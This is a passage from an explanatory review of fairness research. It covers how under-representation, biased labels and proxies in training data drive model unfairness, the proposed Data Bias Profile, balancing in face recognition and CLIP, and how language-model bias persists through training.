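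### Adding bias on purpose

Ceccon and colleagues took seven datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and two sets of medical images, and damaged the training data in controlled ways. To make a group scarce, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of its members. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's favourable labels, such as a high income, to unfavourable ones. To study proxies, they removed features one at a time, starting with the one most closely related to group membership.

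They left the test data undamaged, trained each model ten times and measured gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on favourable and unfavourable cases). The table gives the gap in true positive rate in percentage points. The last column shows how well someone's group can be predicted from the other features, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfectly).

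| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | Whole group deleted | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Local crime rates, non-white communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 0.998 |
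| Skin conditions, dark-skinned people | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| German Credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Census employment data, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Deleting an entire group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases. In the Adult dataset, deleting 80% of the women changed the gap by only one point. Changing the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as deleting all the women. Results for the other models and fairness measures were broadly similar.

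A likely reason is that the same rule works for both groups. If education and occupation predict income in much the same way for men and women, a model can learn most of what it needs from the men. This is harder when one group's data look different, as with an unfamiliar accent or dialect. The experiment did not include any speech or text.

The experiment also only removed people from the data and never added any. Dark-skinned people made up 14% of the original skin images, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they made up half. The test data were "unbiased" only in the sense that nobody had altered them, and the COMPAS test still used arrests as the ground truth.

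### Why proxies make biased labels worse

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 in each group are qualified for a job. The records wrongly list a fifth of group B's qualified members as unqualified, so they show 50 qualified people in A and 40 in B. Assume that nothing else in the data helps predict who is qualified.

| Training data | Can the model tell the groups apart? | Predicted chance for A | Predicted chance for B |
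|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | No | 45% | 45% |
| Both groups | Yes, through a proxy | 50% | 40% |
| Group A only | No, it has never seen group B | 50% | 50% |

Without a proxy for group membership, the model predicts a 45% chance of being qualified for everyone, because the records list 90 of the 200 people as qualified. With a proxy, it predicts each group's recorded rate. An employer who interviewed everyone with a predicted chance of at least 45% would then interview all of group A and none of group B.

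The results from real data fit this pattern. COMPAS and the employment data, which have the weakest proxies, were the only datasets in which changing every favourable label did not significantly widen the gap. But the true positive rate of the advantaged group also fell in both. Removing proxies therefore spreads the damage from biased labels across both groups instead of repairing it, just as the model in the first row underestimates everyone by five points.

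The last row of the table shows that leaving a group out can be better for its members than including them with biased labels. In six of the eight cases Ceccon and colleagues tested, deleting the disadvantaged group gave a narrower gap than changing 20% of the favourable labels. The evidence is fairly weak, because in five of those six cases the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across repetitions. The difference was clearest for unmarried people in Adult, at 13 points. Still, a developer who learns that a group has few records and collects more from the same biased source could make things worse.

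### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose that dataset makers publish a Data Bias Profile, three numbers they can calculate from the dataset alone. One is the difference between the groups' shares of the dataset. Adult is 68% men and 32% women, so the difference is 0.36. Another is the proxy strength in the table above.

The third, called separation difference, is meant to reveal label bias. The dataset's maker trains a model to predict the label, then checks how often it ranks a person with a favourable label above a person with an unfavourable one. Suppose it does so for 90% of pairs within group A and 80% within group B. For pairs drawn from both groups, suppose it succeeds 95% of the time when the favourable case is from A and 75% when it is from B. The separation difference is the average of the two gaps:

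((0.90 − 0.80) + (0.95 − 0.75)) ÷ 2 = 0.15

If some of a group's labels are wrong, the model should have more trouble classifying that group's members, and the separation difference should rise. When the researchers added each kind of bias to their datasets, the matching measure rose and the others stayed fairly flat, except in COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed when labels were altered.

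The profile can also help developers choose a remedy. The Adult dataset has strong proxies for marital status, and removing the strongest one greatly reduced unfairness between married and unmarried people. The same step had almost no effect on the employment data, whose proxies are weak.

Ceccon and colleagues call the profile a proof of concept. They set no thresholds for acceptable bias, and they acknowledge that the numbers may not distinguish a faulty label from a real difference between groups. Separation difference might well have missed the problem with the hospital algorithm, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The profile also requires a record of each person's group, which web-scraped datasets rarely include.

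Biased labels can mislead any audit that relies on them. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), a study of software that outlines structures in medical images, calls this the "biased ruler" effect. In one set of labels, those for younger patients met a high standard only about 70% as often as those for older patients. Testing a model against these labels distorted the measured gap in its performance between age groups, and training on them amplified the bias even when the researchers balanced the age groups. However, an intervention on label quality had no meaningful effect on the original model's gap, and the researchers point to differences in anatomy as another cause.

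### Balanced faces

Many people concluded from *Gender Shades* that face datasets should contain equal numbers from each group. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues tested this idea on software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They built 89 training sets, each containing 5,000 people with 18 photographs per person, and varied only the shares of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. They measured bias as the variance in accuracy across the four groups.

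Some sets with unequal shares of each group gave more even results than a set with equal shares. A set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group had a lower variance at the same average accuracy, about 75%. The lowest variance came from a set with 75% Asian faces, 25% African faces and none from the other two groups. In a separate experiment, models trained only on African faces were less biased than models trained on a balanced set.

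These results show that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy, but they don't reliably show which mix is best. The best of 89 results will be partly due to luck. A model can also lower the variance by getting worse at the faces it used to recognise best. The photographs also differed in framing, with Asian and Indian faces tending to fill more of the frame in the training images than in the test images. An accuracy of 75% is far too low for most practical uses.

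Newer research on face recognition also finds that balancing the training data helps but isn't enough. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and operators set the threshold for a match very high to keep false matches rare. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that balancing can improve the average score for pairs of strangers, but false matches come from the few pairs with the highest scores. They changed the training method to target those extreme scores, which improved fairness beyond what balancing achieved while keeping accuracy competitive. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that balancing by separate ethnic labels may not give the best results, and proposes continuous labels instead.

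Results are more favourable for software that guesses gender, the task studied in *Gender Shades*. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), a model trained on a dataset balanced across combinations of demographic groups performed much more consistently than models trained on two older datasets, with a modest loss of overall accuracy. The datasets may also differ in picture quality or labelling, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

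### Balanced images and captions

Girrbach and colleagues predicted much of the gender bias in CLIP from the pictures and captions in LAION, but they did not change the data and retrain the model. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already run that kind of experiment on another dataset. They trained more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs each, with and without balancing the data.

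A dataset has representation bias if one group appears more often than it should, for example if 80% of the people are men. It has association bias if a group appears more often with certain subjects. If 3% of the pictures of men but only 1% of the pictures of women showed pilots, the association bias for pilots would be two percentage points. Including equal numbers of men and women would not remove this association bias.

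Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias in the models, which is good evidence that the data had helped to cause the bias. Representation bias was easy to correct, since balancing only the last 10% of the training data had a large effect on how readily a model favoured "man" over "woman" for pictures that gave no reason to choose. Association bias changed gradually, in proportion to how long the model had trained on balanced data.

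Proxies were also a problem here. A model may link pilots with men even if the dataset has equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machinery and other pictures link machinery with men. The researchers therefore also tried removing the links between gender and a list of related objects. This further reduced representation bias but left association bias worse than balancing only gender and occupations did, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

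Balanced data made the models better at classifying images but tended to make them worse at matching images with captions. Better data filtering and a newer model design seemed to offset this loss. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that balancing helps but is "insufficient for obtaining fair behavior downstream", meaning in the tasks people eventually use a model for.

### What language models keep from pretraining

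Pretraining is a language model's first training, on web text, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If bias from pretraining remains after fine-tuning, documentation of the web text matters to everyone who uses the model.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that reducing bias in RoBERTa, an early language model, before fine-tuning had little effect on bias afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they either reduced the model's bias, added random noise to the model or replaced it with an untrained copy. The final gaps between groups hardly changed. Surgeons whose biographies used "he" were about 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those whose biographies used "she", however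 much the model's bias had been reduced.

The fine-tuning data predicted the gaps much better than the pretrained model's bias did. If the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's was 6.5% higher. A typical reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with an improvement of only 0.5%.

Balancing the numbers of men's and women's biographies in each occupation barely changed the gaps either. Steed and colleagues suggest that the number of women in an occupation is a proxy for something harder to change, such as the way people write about them. Dropping some of the men's biographies equalises the numbers but doesn't change the wording of the rest. Pretraining mattered in one case, when the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned a group, such as gay people. This removed the bias from a model that had never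 been pretrained, but the pretrained model still rated the word "gay" by itself as toxic, probably because of how people use it on the web.

Many people now give a language model instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether bias persists under prompting in versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral. The models had to decide which of two workers a "he" or "she" referred to. The pattern of bias across 40 occupations was almost the same with and without a prompt, with correlations of at least 0.94. When the prompt included examples balanced between men and women, the correlation was still at least 0.90.

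Bias can shrink even when the correlation is high. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a prompt, but the same occupations remained the most skewed. These results don't contradict those for RoBERTa, because prompting, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the model.

The broadest evidence comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), which tested more than 780 saved copies of language models from different points in their training. The researchers gave each copy pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and counted how often it favoured the stereotype. In one model, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pretraining. It was stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the training text, and it mostly survived later training.

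Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining, but their comparison of 25 training datasets shows how hard that is. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved racial bias in opposite directions on the two. One quality filter raised the overall bias score by 3.7 points on one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 points on another.

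Some of these differences may be due to chance. When the same model was trained ten times on the same data with different random starting points, overall bias scores on that test varied by about four points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the test had them choose between sentences rather than make decisions about people.

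Later training can have larger effects on decisions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research by Wang and colleagues in which models favoured female and Black job applicants but disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, and did so much more strongly after they were trained to follow instructions. The paper also cites evidence that such training reduces openly stated bias more than hidden bias. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, found little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but a good deal when African American English signalled it. Nobody could have predicted all of these results from a dataset card for the web text.

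### Data or model

If bias depends partly on training, correcting the data can't be the whole solution. In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker (2021) argues that the popular belief that bias comes from the data lets model designers avoid responsibility for the harm they cause. Developers choose how large a model is, what it is trained to optimize and when training stops. They usually make these choices to raise average accuracy, which can make the model less accurate for small groups.

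In all her examples, the same data leads to different outcomes. Compressing a model so that it needs less computing power tends to preserve accuracy on common cases and reduce it on rare ones. Some methods of protecting privacy add noise during training, and researchers found that these reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English. Models also tend to learn rare and difficult examples last, so stopping training early can hurt the groups with the fewest examples. In tests of CLIP by Birhane and colleagues, different types of model trained on the same LAION data also had very different fairness gaps.

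Hooker adds that correcting data is often impractical. Developers would have to know in advance which groups to check, and would need labels for those groups and for every proxy for them. Changing the model can take less work.

The best argument for still starting with the data is that bias is easiest to detect there. Developers can examine a dataset before they pay to train a model, and one examination can help everyone who uses the dataset. Measuring whether compression harms a group usually requires test data that identify the group, so faults in a model are hard to find without good data. Hooker offers a partial solution that requires no demographic labels, in which developers compare a compressed model with the original and have people inspect the examples on which the two disagree.

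Which side is right depends on what is wrong with the data. Research on face recognition shows that better training methods can help when a dataset has few examples of a group. But these methods can't reveal that a hospital bill understates how ill someone is, so a developer has to learn that from another source.

### Which facts are worth documenting

The experiments suggest that some facts about a dataset are much better warnings of unfairness than others.

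| Documented fact | Value as a warning |
|---|---|
| A group's share of the training data | Weak for the tables and medical images tested; probably better for faces, speech and dialects |
| Errors in labels that disadvantage one group | Strong, but hard to discover without a second source |
| Strength of proxies | Strong when the labels are also biased |
| How often words and groups appear together | Good for predicting a pretrained model's stereotypes, but changing the counts may not remove them |
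| Which websites the makers removed or filtered | Weak, because the effect varies with the rest of the data and the type of bias |

Documentation usually covers group shares better than proxy strength.

Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to treat their results as an excuse for leaving people out. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data to test models instead of training them. A hundred such examples would make little difference to a training set of 50,000 but could reveal a large fairness gap when used for testing. They also advise developers to find and compare several possible labels before choosing one.
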